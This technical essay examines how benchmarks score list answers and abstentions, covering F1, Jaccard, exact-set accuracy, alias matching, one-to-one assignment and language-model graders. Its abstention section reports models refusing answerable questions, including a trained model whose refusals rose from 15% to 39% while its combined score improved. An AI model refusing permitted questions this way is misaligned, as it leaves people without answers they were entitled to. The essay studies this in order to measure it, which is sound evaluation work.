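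The scores can differ when the model is allowed to choose more than one option. If the correct answer is B and the model selects B and C, its Jaccard score is 0.50, its F1 is 0.67, and its exact-set accuracy is 0.

*SATA-BENCH* has 1,604 questions with at least two correct options each, on subjects such as law, biomedicine and news. The models were told that every question had at least two correct options, but not how many. The table shows some of the results. The last column is the share of questions on which the respondent selected the right number of options, whether or not those options were correct.

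| Respondent | Exact set | Jaccard | Precision | Recall | Right number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 73.9% | 87.5% | 81.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 75.2% | 85.5% | 85.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 55.6% | 89.6% | 60.6% | 22.1% |
| Non-expert people | 17.9% | 45.0% | 60.6% | 54.4% | 34.1% |
| Phi3 7B | 3.0% | 34.6% | 87.3% | 35.7% | 7.2% |

No model completed more than 42% of the sets, though the models may still have known at least half of the answers. A complete set must have the right number of options, so dividing the first column by the last gives the share of right-sized answers that were fully correct. That share is 91% for o3, so when o3 chose the right number of options, it nearly always chose the right ones, although those questions may have been easier.

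Most models selected too few options. Llama 3.1 70B selected 1.1 fewer than the correct number on average, which explains its high precision and low recall. It had the same exact-set accuracy as the non-experts, but they selected the correct number of options more often and included wrong options much more often. Exact-set accuracy alone doesn't show this difference.

An experiment on three of the models supports the idea that counting was the main difficulty. Telling them how many options were correct on each question raised their average exact-set accuracy from 33.0% to 54.0%. Telling them only the average number across the benchmark lowered it to 27.3%. The researchers also split each question into single-answer questions, each with one of the correct options and all the wrong ones. Accuracy was then 45.5%, counting a question as correct only if every part was right. Neither remedy is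 available in ordinary use, because someone who knows how many items belong on the list usually knows what they are.

A poor strategy can still earn a respectable overlap score. Five of the six subject areas have a fixed number of options, and a program that selected every option would get an average Jaccard score of between 0.32 and 0.44 on them. Phi3 7B's score of 0.35 is no better than that, even though most of the options it selected were correct.

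The scorer somewhat influenced that result. Small models often failed to produce a readable list, so the researchers selected every option whose first-token probability was above a threshold. They tuned each model's threshold on 100 separate questions to maximize the Jaccard score, so it wasn't necessarily best for exact-set accuracy. And because the probabilities add up to 1, a model that strongly favors one correct option leaves little probability for the others.

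The proposed alternative, Choice Funnel, selects the most probable option, removes it from the question and asks again. It stops when "None of the above" is the most probable answer or when a probability passes a set limit. This raised Phi3's exact-set accuracy from 3.0% to 29.3% and its Jaccard score from 34.6% to 61.9%, without changing the model. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option did almost as well for Phi3, with 25.5% and 60.0%.

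Yes/no questions had a very different effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. With a probability threshold, the model selected too few options, and its precision was 72.2% and its recall 45.8%. With yes/no questions, it answered yes to nearly every option, so precision fell to 40.3% and recall rose to 89.5%. Its Jaccard score barely changed, from 40.0% to 40.2%, so looking at that score alone would not reveal that the model had gone from selecting too few options to selecting too many. Exact-set accuracy, however, fell from 8.9% to 0.1%.

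### Averaging per question or pooling the items

The usual way to get one number for a whole benchmark is to score each question and average the scores. Another is to pool the items by adding up s, m and n over all the questions and applying the formula once.

Suppose one question has 4 reference items and another has 40. The table compares two models that never add a wrong item.

| Items found | F1 on the short list | F1 on the long list | Average F1 | Pooled F1 |
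|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 and 10 of 40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 1 of 4 and 40 of 40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Averaging gives the two models equal scores. Pooling gives a much higher score to the model that did well on the long list, because that list has ten times as many items. Pooling makes sense if each item matters equally, for example when the questions are batches of one large search. If each question comes from a different user, averaging is fairer.

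A single long, wrong answer can also sharply lower a pooled score. Suppose a model perfectly answers 99 questions with four reference items each, then lists 400 wrong items on the hundredth. Its average F1 is 0.99, but its pooled F1 is 0.66.

Neither method prevents an easy type of question from dominating the score if the benchmark has many questions of that type. El Hamdani and colleagues' benchmark has 19,137 questions about 50 relations, or types of fact, such as the awards a person has won. They weight each relation equally in the final F1 to keep easy ones, such as the languages a person speaks, from inflating it.

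A less obvious mistake is to average precision and recall first and then compute F1 from the two averages. Suppose a model has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 on one question, and a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1 on another. F1 is 0.33 on each question, and so is the average. But average precision and average recall are both 0.6, which would give an F1 of 0.6. The first answer was far too short and the second far too long, but averaging first lets the high value from each offset the low value from the other.

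### DeepSearchQA

Gupta and colleagues compute F1 for each question and average the scores. They also report how many answers were completely right, and the difference between the two figures shows how much partial credit can add.

The benchmark from Gupta and colleagues has 900 prompts in 17 fields, and an agent has to search the web to answer them. One prompt is to list every country with a population of 1 to 2 million, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Naming the source and year keeps the reference list stable. Three reviewers researched the questions without seeing the stored answers, and Gupta and colleagues then resolved any disagreements and removed ambiguous prompts.

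An agent has to decide for itself when such a list is complete. It misses items if it stops too early and tends to include items that don't belong if it continues too long. Gupta and colleagues sort each answer into one of four categories.

- A fully correct answer has every reference item and nothing else.
- An answer that is correct with extraneous items has every reference item and at least one wrong one.
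- A partially correct answer has some of the reference items but not all, with or without wrong ones.
- A fully incorrect answer has none of the reference items.

The category for extraneous items is meant to catch over-listing, such as a list of the planets that includes Pluto. That answer has an F1 of 0.94, because eight of its nine items are right, but it doesn't count as fully correct.

When a benchmark labels a question as having a single answer, a reply that lists extra answers counts as a failure. If an agent is asked for the capital of Australia and replies "Canberra or Sydney", it hasn't committed to an answer, but the F1 formula would still give it 0.67. A scorer therefore needs a separate rule for single-answer questions. "Which US states border Maine?" also has only one correct answer, New Hampshire, but the benchmark treats it as a list question, so an agent that adds Vermont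 keeps its F1 score of 0.67.

The table covers four of the ten systems that Gupta and colleagues compared. The partially correct share is what remains after subtracting the other three categories.

| System | Fully correct | Extraneous items | Partially correct | Fully incorrect | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 14.1% | 79.0% |
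| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 9.9% | 20.8% | 12.8% | 76.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 71.0% | 22.2% |

The leading agent has an F1 of 81.9%, and 66.1% of its answers are fully correct. Fully incorrect answers add nothing to the average, so the remaining 15.8 points come from the 24% of answers in the two middle categories. Those answers therefore have an average F1 of about 0.66, roughly what an answer gets for finding half of the reference items and adding nothing wrong. The average for these middle categories is almost the same for GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

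Gemini Deep Research Agent and GPT-5 Pro are practically tied on fully correct answers, since each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. Most of the difference in their F1 scores comes from fully incorrect answers, which GPT-5 Pro gave more often. Gemini's agent is therefore the better choice for users who can work with an incomplete list, but it has little advantage for those who need a complete one.

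Gupta and colleagues call the gap between F1 and full correctness the "Last Mile Problem", and attribute it to missing obscure items and to adding more items after the list is complete. The leading agent seems to have omitted items somewhat more often than it added extras, since 13.7% of its answers lacked at least one item and 10.3% had every item plus extras. Some of the partially correct answers probably had both faults.

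Some newer systems have higher scores and a smaller gap between F1 and accuracy. Moonshot AI's launch page for Kimi K2.6 lists an F1 of 92.5% and an accuracy of 83.0% for that model, compared with 91.3% and 80.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Gemini 3.1 Pro has an F1 of 81.9% and an accuracy of 60.2%, a gap of almost 22 points. Its F1 is the same as Gemini Deep Research Agent's, but its share of fully correct answers is 6 points lower, although the two tests may have differed in their tools and graders.

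In July 2026, the highest F1 on LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* page, which collects published results, was 95.0%, for Kimi K3. Without the model's accuracy, we can't tell what share of its lists were complete. That share can't be more than 95%, because a complete list scores 1 on both accuracy and F1, and F1 also gives credit for incomplete lists.

Mixing the two scores produces misleading rankings. In June 2026, LLM Stats, another site that collects results, ranked Kimi K2.6 fourth with a score of 0.830, which is its accuracy. The same page lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.931, which is probably an F1, since Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.913. By F1, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 would be less than a point apart instead of ten.

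OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* page scores the same questions only by whether the list is complete and has no extras. For one question, the reference answer lists the five universities that appear in three QS rankings for 2021. An agent found Harvard and Yale but missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford. Its precision was 1, its recall 0.40 and its F1 0.57, but OpenRouter gave it 0, the same score as an answer with no correct names. The question also requires alphabetical order, which neither kind of score checks.

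OpenRouter uses the benchmark to compare search engines and search budgets, and a strict score suits that purpose because a full list usually takes several searches. Using one of the search engines, Claude Opus 5 completed 34.8% of lists with one turn of searching, 58.0% with five and 77.0% with twenty-five. The 77.0% was the best score on the page in August 2026. The agents could read only excerpts from search results, so they had less information than those in Gupta and colleagues' comparison.

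However, a strict score needs many questions to detect small differences. Claude's 77.0% came from 745 questions and still has a 95% range of 73.9% to 79.9%. OpenRouter warns that small gaps between engines are noisy and treats a gap as unresolved when the ranges overlap. F1 gives partly right answers a score between 0 and 1, so it usually varies less from question to question and can often detect a small improvement with fewer questions.

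### Choosing a score for the use

The best score depends on how someone will use the list and which error would be worse. Epoch AI describes a web research benchmark, FutureSearch's DeepResearchBench, that uses precision, recall, F1 or a right-or-wrong mark depending on the kind of task.

| Use of the list | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It goes straight into a calculation or a legal form | Exact-set accuracy | One missing or wrong item can spoil the result |
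| A person will check every item, as in a search for relevant studies | Recall, with a limit on length | The person can delete a wrong item but won't notice a missing one |
| Each item triggers a costly action, such as closing an account | Precision, with a minimum recall | A wrong item does harm, and a missing one can wait |
| Part of the list is useful, and both errors cost about the same | F1 or Jaccard | Either kind of error lowers the score |
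| The reader will look only at the top of the list | Reciprocal rank | The position of the right item matters |

Recall and precision need those limits because each is easy to maximize alone. Listing everything gives perfect recall, and listing only the most certain item gives nearly perfect precision. Phi3 got its 87% precision on SATA-BENCH by doing something close to the latter.

A weighted form of F1 is an alternative when one error is worse but the other still matters. For precision P and recall R, it is

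F(β) = (1 + β²)PR/(β²P + R).

Setting β to 1 gives ordinary F1. Higher values give more weight to recall and lower values give more weight to precision.

| Answer to the audio-guide question | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish missing | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Spanish added | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Twenty languages, including all four | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

With β = 2, the list of twenty languages scores above 0.5. That is too generous for a visitor choosing an audio guide, but may be reasonable for a researcher who would rather read sixteen irrelevant abstracts than miss a relevant one. The choice between F1 and Jaccard matters much less. Jaccard is easier to explain, since 0.60 means that 60% of the items in either list are in both, while F1 is easier to compare with published results because they use it more often.

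A benchmark can publish s, m and n for each question with almost no extra work, whichever score it uses for its ranking. Li's procedure already produces those counts, because the grader marks each expected item as found or missing and lists any extra answers separately. Readers can use the counts to calculate every score in the first table and to tell whether a model tends to stop too early or list too much.

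## Deciding when two list items match

F1 and the Jaccard score both depend on how many items two lists share. A model's answer is text, so a scorer first has to split it into items and then decide whether, for example, "PSG" and "Paris Saint-Germain" are the same team. A mistake at either step can greatly lower a correct answer's score.

### Cutting an answer into items

*KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,183 questions that ask for complete lists, such as the parts of the digestive tract. It uses a typical rule that splits the answer and the reference at commas, semicolons and line breaks, strips markers such as "1)" and "•", trims spaces and drops duplicates.

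This works well when each item is on its own line, but not when the items are in an ordinary sentence. The table shows what happens when the rule is applied to four correct answers to the audio-guide question and the resulting pieces are compared with the four reference languages by exact match.

| Response | Pieces after splitting | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four languages on separate lines | English / French / German / Polish | 1.00 |
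| "Audio guides are available in:" and then the same four lines | Audio guides are available in: / English / French / German / Polish | 0.89 |
| English, French, German and Polish | English / French / German and Polish | 0.57 |
| The museum offers audio guides in English, French, German and Polish. | The museum offers audio guides in English / French / German and Polish | 0.29 |

Also splitting at "and" would fix the third row, but it would cut "Trinidad and Tobago" in two. Commas in names cause the same problem. If the reference is "Paris, London, Washington, D.C.", the rule finds four items instead of three. An exact copy of the reference still scores 1, because the rule splits both texts the same way, but an answer with "Washington DC" matches only two of the four items.

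A numbered list avoids most of these problems. In *ListQA*, an Amazon benchmark, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) ask models to number their items. A search pattern then extracts the text after each number, skipping any introductory sentence and not splitting items at commas. But the pattern requires a line break before each number, so a response that opens with "1." would lose its first item unless the program adds a line break. It also takes everything after the last number as the last item, so in a simple list a closing remark becomes part of that item. Some responses contain no list, so they have no items to match. This happened on 9.5% of questions when Gemma 4 31B reasoned before answering.

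Items with sub-fields are harder to match. A question may ask for each undefeated basketball team along with its year, record and tournament result. ListQA requires these details on labelled lines under the team's name. One response instead gave the tournament results in a sentence after the list, and the scorer marked all three wrong.

How much one wrong field lowers the score depends on what the scorer counts as a unit. ListQA scores an item together with its fields, so a team listed with the wrong year gets no credit. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) takes answers as JSON and scores each pair of label and value separately, so a wrong year makes only that pair incorrect.

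Counting pairs requires the labels to match too. In one ListQA example, the reference label is "Name of the work" and the model wrote "Work". ListQA accepts this, but a literal comparison of pairs would not. Specifying the labels in the prompt could prevent this mismatch.

### Why an unrecognised name costs more than a missing one

Suppose a question asks which teams Lionel Messi has played for, and the reference list is Barcelona, Paris Saint-Germain, Inter Miami and Argentina. A model names all four but writes "PSG". If the scorer doesn't match the abbreviation to the full name, it counts Paris Saint-Germain as missing and "PSG" as an incorrect extra team.

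| Answer | Shared items | Items in the answer | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, with "PSG" recognised | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four, with "PSG" not recognised | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Paris Saint-Germain left out | 3 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

A model can score higher by leaving out an item than by giving it under an alias the scorer doesn't recognise. If everything else in a list of n items is right, the alias lowers F1 by 1/n and the omission lowers it by 1/(2n − 1), so on long lists the alias lowers F1 by almost twice as much.

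Manning (2006), in *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, described the same effect in programs that mark the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Labelling "Palo Alto" as an organisation lowers both precision and recall, while missing the name lowers only recall. Of the 887 errors that Manning's system made on a standard test, 649 were of kinds that F1 penalises at least twice. Manning concluded that optimising for F1 trains a system to leave doubtful names unmarked, although most users would prefer a slightly wrong label to none.

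A model that lists items faces a similar incentive. Adding a doubtful item raises its expected score only if the item's chance of earning credit is above a threshold, which is 43% for the three-team answer. That chance depends on the wording as well as the fact. If a model is 90% sure of the fourth team but has only a 40% chance of using a name the scorer accepts, its chance of credit is 36%, so it does better to leave the team out.

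A scorer can often fail to recognise a correct answer given under a different name. *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework* (2021) tested a system on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions that often have several valid answers. In a hand check of 25 predictions that the scorer had marked wrong, 13 were reference answers in different words, 7 were right but missing from the reference, and 5 were actually wrong.

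The sample is small, so the true share of right answers among these "errors" could be from about 61% to 91%. Even so, the effect on precision is large. The scorer accepted 2,046 of the system's predictions and rejected 1,323, for a precision of 61%. If 80% of the rejected predictions were right, and none repeated an answer already credited, the precision would be 92%.

### Identifiers and alias tables

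The most direct remedy is to allow only one name for each item. Select-all-that-apply questions do this with option letters. El Hamdani and colleagues give each person, place or organisation a unique name based on its Wikipedia page title. For each question, their program looks up candidate answers in a knowledge base and arranges their names in a tree of tokens. The model can choose only tokens that continue one of those names, and after each name it writes a separator or stops. It can't write "PSG" when the permitted name is "Paris Saint-Germain FC", and the list is easy to split at the separators.

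Restricting answers to a candidate list raised Llama-3.1-70B's F1 from 32.3% to 46.0% on the paper's own benchmark and from 8.7% to 32.0% on KAMEL, a set of more specialised questions. I doubt that all of the gain comes from recognising aliases, because the list also rules out many wrong answers and can supply missing detail. When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, a model wrote "marble" without the restriction and "Tuckahoe marble", the reference answer, with it. The model may have learned the exact stone, or "Tuckahoe marble" may have been the most likely permitted answer containing "marble". The method also needs a suitable candidate list and control over how the model picks tokens, which companies rarely give users of their closed models.

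With an alias table, the model can use any of an item's listed names, and the scorer translates them afterwards. *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark whose questions have 13 answers on average, counts a reference item as found if the answer contains its name or one of its aliases. It is safest to convert every name to its item's identifier before counting. Otherwise, an answer that gives both "PSG" and "Paris Saint-Germain" seems to contain one correct team and one invented one.

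Alias tables inevitably miss some names, and approximate string matching is a poor substitute. El Hamdani and colleagues cite a question about who owns a Paris Métro station, for which the reference answer is "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)". The wrong answer "Paris" is more similar to that string than the right answer "RATP Group".

Some aliases also belong to more than one item. "Congo" can mean either of two countries, and if both are in the reference, a single "Congo" shouldn't earn credit for both.

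### Rules first, then a grader

KnowledgeBerg uses a language-model grader only for items that simple rules can't match. The scorer first normalises case, spacing, character encoding and final punctuation, then accepts exact matches. It sends the remaining items to the grader, Qwen3-30B, along with the full reference list. The grader checks whether each item means the same as any reference item. Its instructions are to accept abbreviations, translations and minor misspellings, and to answer "false" when unsure.

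This takes little compute, because the easy items need no grader and the grader checks the rest in one batch. It also suits a benchmark in 17 languages, where an alias table would need entries in every language.

The weakness is that the grader accepts an item without identifying which reference item it matches. A separate step pairs the accepted items with unused reference items. Suppose a model answers the Messi question with "Barcelona, PSG, Paris SG". The rules match Barcelona, and the grader correctly accepts the other two names. The pairing step could then match "PSG" with Paris Saint-Germain and "Paris SG" with Inter Miami, which would give an F1 of 0.86. The answer names only two of the four teams, so its F1 should be 0.67 if the scorer merges the repeated team, or 0.57 if it counts the repeat as an extra item. Asking the grader for the number of the matching reference item would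 fix this.

### One-to-one assignment

In one-to-one assignment, each answer item can match at most one reference item, and vice versa. A scorer can calculate the similarity of every possible pair and then choose a set of pairs. The obvious method is a greedy one, which takes the most similar pair, removes both items and repeats. This can go wrong when an early pair includes the only acceptable match for another item.

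Suppose the question is which universities a scientist attended. The next table gives the word-overlap F1 for each pair, with the reference items across the top.

| Answer | University of London | Sorbonne | Heidelberg University |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Paris (Sorbonne) | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| London | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Heidelberg | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Greedy matching first pairs the two Heidelbergs, at 0.67. The next-highest value is 0.57, so it pairs "University of Paris (Sorbonne)" with "University of London", because they share the words "university" and "of". That leaves "London" paired with "Sorbonne". A grader would reject the last two pairs, so a completely correct answer would get an F1 of 0.33.

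Optimal matching picks the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. The greedy pairs total 1.24, while pairing "University of Paris (Sorbonne)" with "Sorbonne" and "London" with "University of London" gives 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.67 = 1.57, the highest total of the six possible arrangements. The grader then receives three sensible pairs and can accept them all.

Trying every arrangement soon becomes impractical, since two lists of ten items can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways. Standard algorithms find the best pairing in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the list length. The idea is older than language models. A comment under Manning's post describes how ACE, a programme for evaluating systems that extract information from text, paired a system's findings with the reference to maximise the final score.

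But optimal matching still depends on the similarity scores. If the model had written "University of Paris" without "(Sorbonne)", its overlap would be 0.67 with "University of London" and 0 with "Sorbonne". Optimal matching would then choose the wrong pairs too, and a grader given one pair at a time couldn't correct them.

### ListQA

ListQA combines optimal matching with a grader. Its 9,045 questions come from 3,765 Wikipedia tables, and each asks for three to ten items. Some ask for a simple list, such as the films that won an award between two dates, while others also ask for details of each item. Forty-four annotators wrote the questions, and a second person checked each one. A later audit of 481 questions found errors in 8.

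1. The search pattern extracts the items from the answer and the reference.
2. The scorer calculates the word overlap of every possible pair.
3. An assignment algorithm picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap.
4. A grader, GPT-OSS-120B, sees the question and one pair at a time and marks the item correct or incorrect. Items without a partner count as incorrect.
5. The scorer calculates precision, recall and F1 from the items marked correct.

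One question asks which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. The reference has four films: *Vaselinetjie*, *Kanarie*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Gaia*. The model listed three of them in a different order, left out *Kanarie* and added *Wonderlus*. Matching ignores order, so the three correct films all count, and precision, recall and F1 are each 0.75.

The scorer left *Wonderlus* unpaired because it shares no word with *Kanarie*. Pairs with no overlap seem never to reach the grader, which would mean that "PSG" still doesn't match "Paris Saint-Germain". Such cases must be rare in ListQA, though. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran rescored two models on the whole benchmark using similarity of meaning instead of word overlap, each model's average F1 changed by less than 0.002.

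People graded 3,313 items from 571 answers by three models to test the method. The assignment step had paired 3,303 of the items correctly, or 99.7%. That figure slightly overstates how well the step finds matches, because most of the items were wrong and many had no true match to find. I estimate that about 900 items were right. Even if all ten pairing errors affected those items, their error rate would be only about 1%.

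The F1 scores from the automatic method had a correlation of 0.965 with those from human marking. The table gives the results for each model.

| Model | Answers | F1 from human marks | Automatic F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 200 | 0.349 | 0.328 | 0.974 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 180 | 0.374 | 0.346 | 0.958 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 191 | 0.164 | 0.150 | 0.951 |

The automatic scores are 6–9% lower than the human ones for all three models, a consistent bias that a high correlation doesn't rule out. On single items, the grader agreed with people 92.8% of the time. A rule that accepts any pair with a word overlap of at least 0.5 agreed with them 89.3% of the time, so most of the accuracy is available without a grader. ListQA's items are mostly short names, dates and titles, and a grader would probably help more on a benchmark with longer or more varied items.

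The models did poorly on the benchmark. GPT-5.4 had the best F1 without reasoning first, at 36.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always reasons, reached 60.7%. Putting the source page in the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 34.6% to 84.7%. Some of that rise could come from copying names exactly as the reference spells them, but human marking raised the scores in the table by less than 3 points. Missing knowledge therefore explains far more of the low scores than bad matching does.

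About 15% of the questions require a particular order. For these, ListQA has a stricter score that pairs items by position, the first with the first and so on. On those questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 was 55.5% under the usual pairing and 43.1% under the strict one. The gap reflects omissions as well as bad ordering. If a model leaves out the first of four items and lists the rest in the right order, every remaining item moves up one place, so the strict score is 0.

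### Grading pairs or the whole list

A simpler method is to show a grader both lists and ask whether the answer is right. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that the grader's verdicts agreed poorly with human marks, but give no figure. They argue that a grader tends to accept a whole list when most of its items look plausible, and so overlooks an invented or missing item. A single verdict also provides no counts for calculating precision and recall.

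ListQA's references average 4.67 items, so if a model's answers are about as long, grading pairs of items takes roughly 42,000 calls to the grader instead of 9,045. Without the assignment step, comparing every answer item with every reference item would take more than four times as many calls as grading the assigned pairs.

A middle course is to give the grader both lists but require a separate decision on each item. KnowledgeBerg does this for the items its rules can't match, and Anthropic's procedure for DeepSearchQA does it for whole answers. A grader given the full reference list can match "University of Paris" to the Sorbonne, while one given a single pair can't if the item was paired with the wrong reference. It is unclear whether a grader given both lists judges each item as accurately as one given a single pair, because neither Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran nor Zhang and colleagues compare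 the two directly. For short lists I would try giving the grader both lists first, since that needs only one call per answer, and check a sample by hand.

### When the reference list is incomplete

Even perfect matching can't make up for a reference that lacks a correct item. Suppose the museum also offers a Spanish audio guide that the reference omits. A model that lists all five languages gets an F1 of 0.89, lower than the F1 of 1 for a model that leaves out only Spanish.

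Amouyal and colleagues measured how often QAMPARI's answer lists omit right answers. One of them spent up to 12 minutes on each of 200 test questions, looking for more right answers in Wikipedia. The search found at least one for 70% of the questions and added 3.13 answers on average, about a quarter of the usual list length. Some answers may still be missing, because 12 minutes was not always enough to find everything. With the longer lists, precision rose for every model they rescored, recall changed little and the order of the models stayed the same.

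ListQA builds each reference from a single Wikipedia table. Its checkers looked for missing items and the later audit looked for errors, but both used that same table, so neither would catch an item missing from it. The dates in many of the questions reduce this risk by narrowing down what belongs on the list. KnowledgeBerg reduces it further by choosing topics with a fixed, authoritative list, though many questions people ask have no such list.

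Pooling takes less work than searching for gaps from scratch. The benchmark's makers collect every item that at least one system listed but the reference lacks, and people check each one. If three systems answer the audio-guide question and their only extra items are Spanish and Dutch, only those two languages need checking. Items that several systems list are a good place to start, although systems trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

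*NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) reports a similar exercise on questions that mostly have one stored answer. Human raters judged the competing systems' predictions that didn't match the reference and accepted some as fully valid. Among sampled questions with a "possibly correct" prediction, 18% had an answer that depended on when someone asked. Raters agreed only 61.3% of the time on questions of ambiguity, and equally plausible predictions often got "definitely correct" from one rater and "possibly correct" from another. A pool therefore needs a written rule for what counts as correct before checking starts.

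After adding an item, the makers have to rescore every system, because the longer reference lowers the recall of systems that missed it. With Spanish in the reference, the five-language answer rises from 0.89 to 1 and the four-language answer falls from 1 to 0.89. Pooling also favours the systems that took part. A later system may find a correct item that none of them listed, and it will lose precision for that item until someone checks it.

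## Questions that have no answer

The museum leaflet doesn't give the cost of the building, so any figure is a wrong answer to "What did the building cost?" A scorer has to credit an abstention instead, however the model words it. The correct response also depends on why the question has no ordinary answer.

### Four different cases

| Case | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The source is silent | "What did the building cost?" | The leaflet doesn't say |
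| The premise is false | "When does the rooftop café close?", when there is no café | There is no café |
| The true answer is "none" | "Which floors are closed?", when the leaflet states that all are open | None |
| The model doesn't know | "Who designed the building?", asked without the leaflet | Ines Falk, or an honest "I don't know" |

If a leaflet states that every floor is open, the correct answer to "Which floors are closed?" is "none", and "I don't know" is wrong. Confusing "none" with "not stated" can be dangerous. A diner with an allergy needs to know whether a dish contains no allergens or the menu doesn't list them. If a benchmark stores an empty list for both cases, its scores don't show whether a model confused them.

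If a visitor asks when a café closes and the café doesn't exist, "I don't know when the café closes" avoids inventing a time but doesn't correct the false premise. Benchmark makers have to decide whether to accept that answer. When the question has an ordinary reference answer but the model doesn't know it, the scorer needs a rule for how much credit to give an abstention compared with a wrong answer.

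*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) divides unanswerable questions more finely, into six categories. Besides missing information and false premises, these include ambiguous questions, sources that contradict themselves (revenue is both $10 million and $12 million), questions that need more detail than the source has, and requests for an opinion that facts can't settle, such as which of two paintings is more beautiful.

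### Detecting an abstention

A fixed label is the easiest form of abstention to detect. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a study of ways to make models decline, counts a response as an abstention if it begins with "ABSTAIN". A rule like this misses abstentions in the model's own words, and offering a label can change how often the model abstains. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%.

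Detecting abstentions with a list of phrases lets models write freely. In the next table, a response counts as an abstention if it contains "I don't know", "cannot", "not mentioned" or "unknown".

| Question | Response | Really an abstention? | Phrase list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the building cost? | I don't know. | Yes | Yes |
| What did the building cost? | The leaflet gives no figure. | Yes | No |
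| What did the building cost? | You would have to ask the museum. | Yes | No |
| What did the building cost? | The cost is not mentioned, but it was probably €20 million. | No | Yes |
| Can visitors bring dogs? | Visitors cannot bring dogs. | No | Yes |
| Who is buried under the Arc de Triomphe? | The Unknown Soldier | No | Yes |

With a longer list of refusal phrases, the scorer catches more refusals but also mistakes more answers for refusals. Punctuation can cause errors too. If the scorer deletes apostrophes from the response but not from the list, "I don't know" becomes "I dont know" and no longer matches.

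A language-model grader can judge the whole response. Moon compared one with a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. On prompts without the "I abstain" line, the grader classed about 20% of replies as abstentions, and the phrase rule missed more than a third of those. For three of the four model families, it missed nearly all of them. On 240 random replies with hand-checked labels, the grader was right on 97.1% and the rule-based scorer on 83.8%. The rule-based scorer also matched answers against aliases, so some of its errors were unrelated to abstention.

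The grader also defined abstention more broadly, because its "not attempted" category can include a reply that discusses the topic without answering. For one reasoning model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the phrase rule counted 1%. A published abstention rate therefore means little without a description of how abstentions were counted.

### A model that always refuses

If 30% of a benchmark's questions are unanswerable, a program that refuses every question scores 30%. The table shows four models' results on 100 such questions.

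| Model | Right on 70 answerable questions | Right on 30 unanswerable questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 (0%) | 30 (100%) | 30% |
| Never refuses | 49 (70%) | 0 (0%) | 49% |
| Cautious | 35 (50%) | 27 (90%) | 62% |
| Bold | 56 (80%) | 6 (20%) | 62% |

The cautious and bold models have the same overall accuracy but would be useful to different people. Their tie also depends on the mix of questions. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the cautious model would score 70% and the bold one 50%. A report should therefore give accuracy separately for each group. For answerable questions, it also helps to count refusals and wrong answers separately, because both lower accuracy but a wrong answer can mislead someone.

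A test with only unanswerable questions has the opposite weakness, because it can't detect needless refusals. In one part of *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, refusal is the correct response to all 100 questions, so a program that always prints "ABSTAIN" would get 100%. A separate 50-question test included answerable questions, and with the method under study, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini refused 10% of the questions they should have answered.

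Always refusing can even score higher than every model tested. In *Omni-Persona*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a model photos, voice clips and descriptions of four people, then ask about someone it has to identify, for example from a new photo. That person is missing from the material in 359 of the 750 questions, so always abstaining would score 47.9%. The best model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, scored 39.3%. Gemini 3.6 Flash was best on answerable questions, at 60.1%, but abstained on only 9.2% of the unanswerable ones and scored 35.7% overall. The benchmark detects abstentions by keyword, so it may have missed some of the models' refusals.

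Their training experiments show that a combined score can rise while a model gets worse at answering questions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with several rewards, one of them for locating the right person in the material. Leaving out that reward raised the combined score from 34.0% to 45.7%, but the share of answerable questions the model got right fell from 40.7% to 31.5%, and the share it refused rose from 15% to 39%. The combined score rose because the model abstained more often on all questions, whether or not they had an answer.

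### SQuAD 2.0 and empty lists

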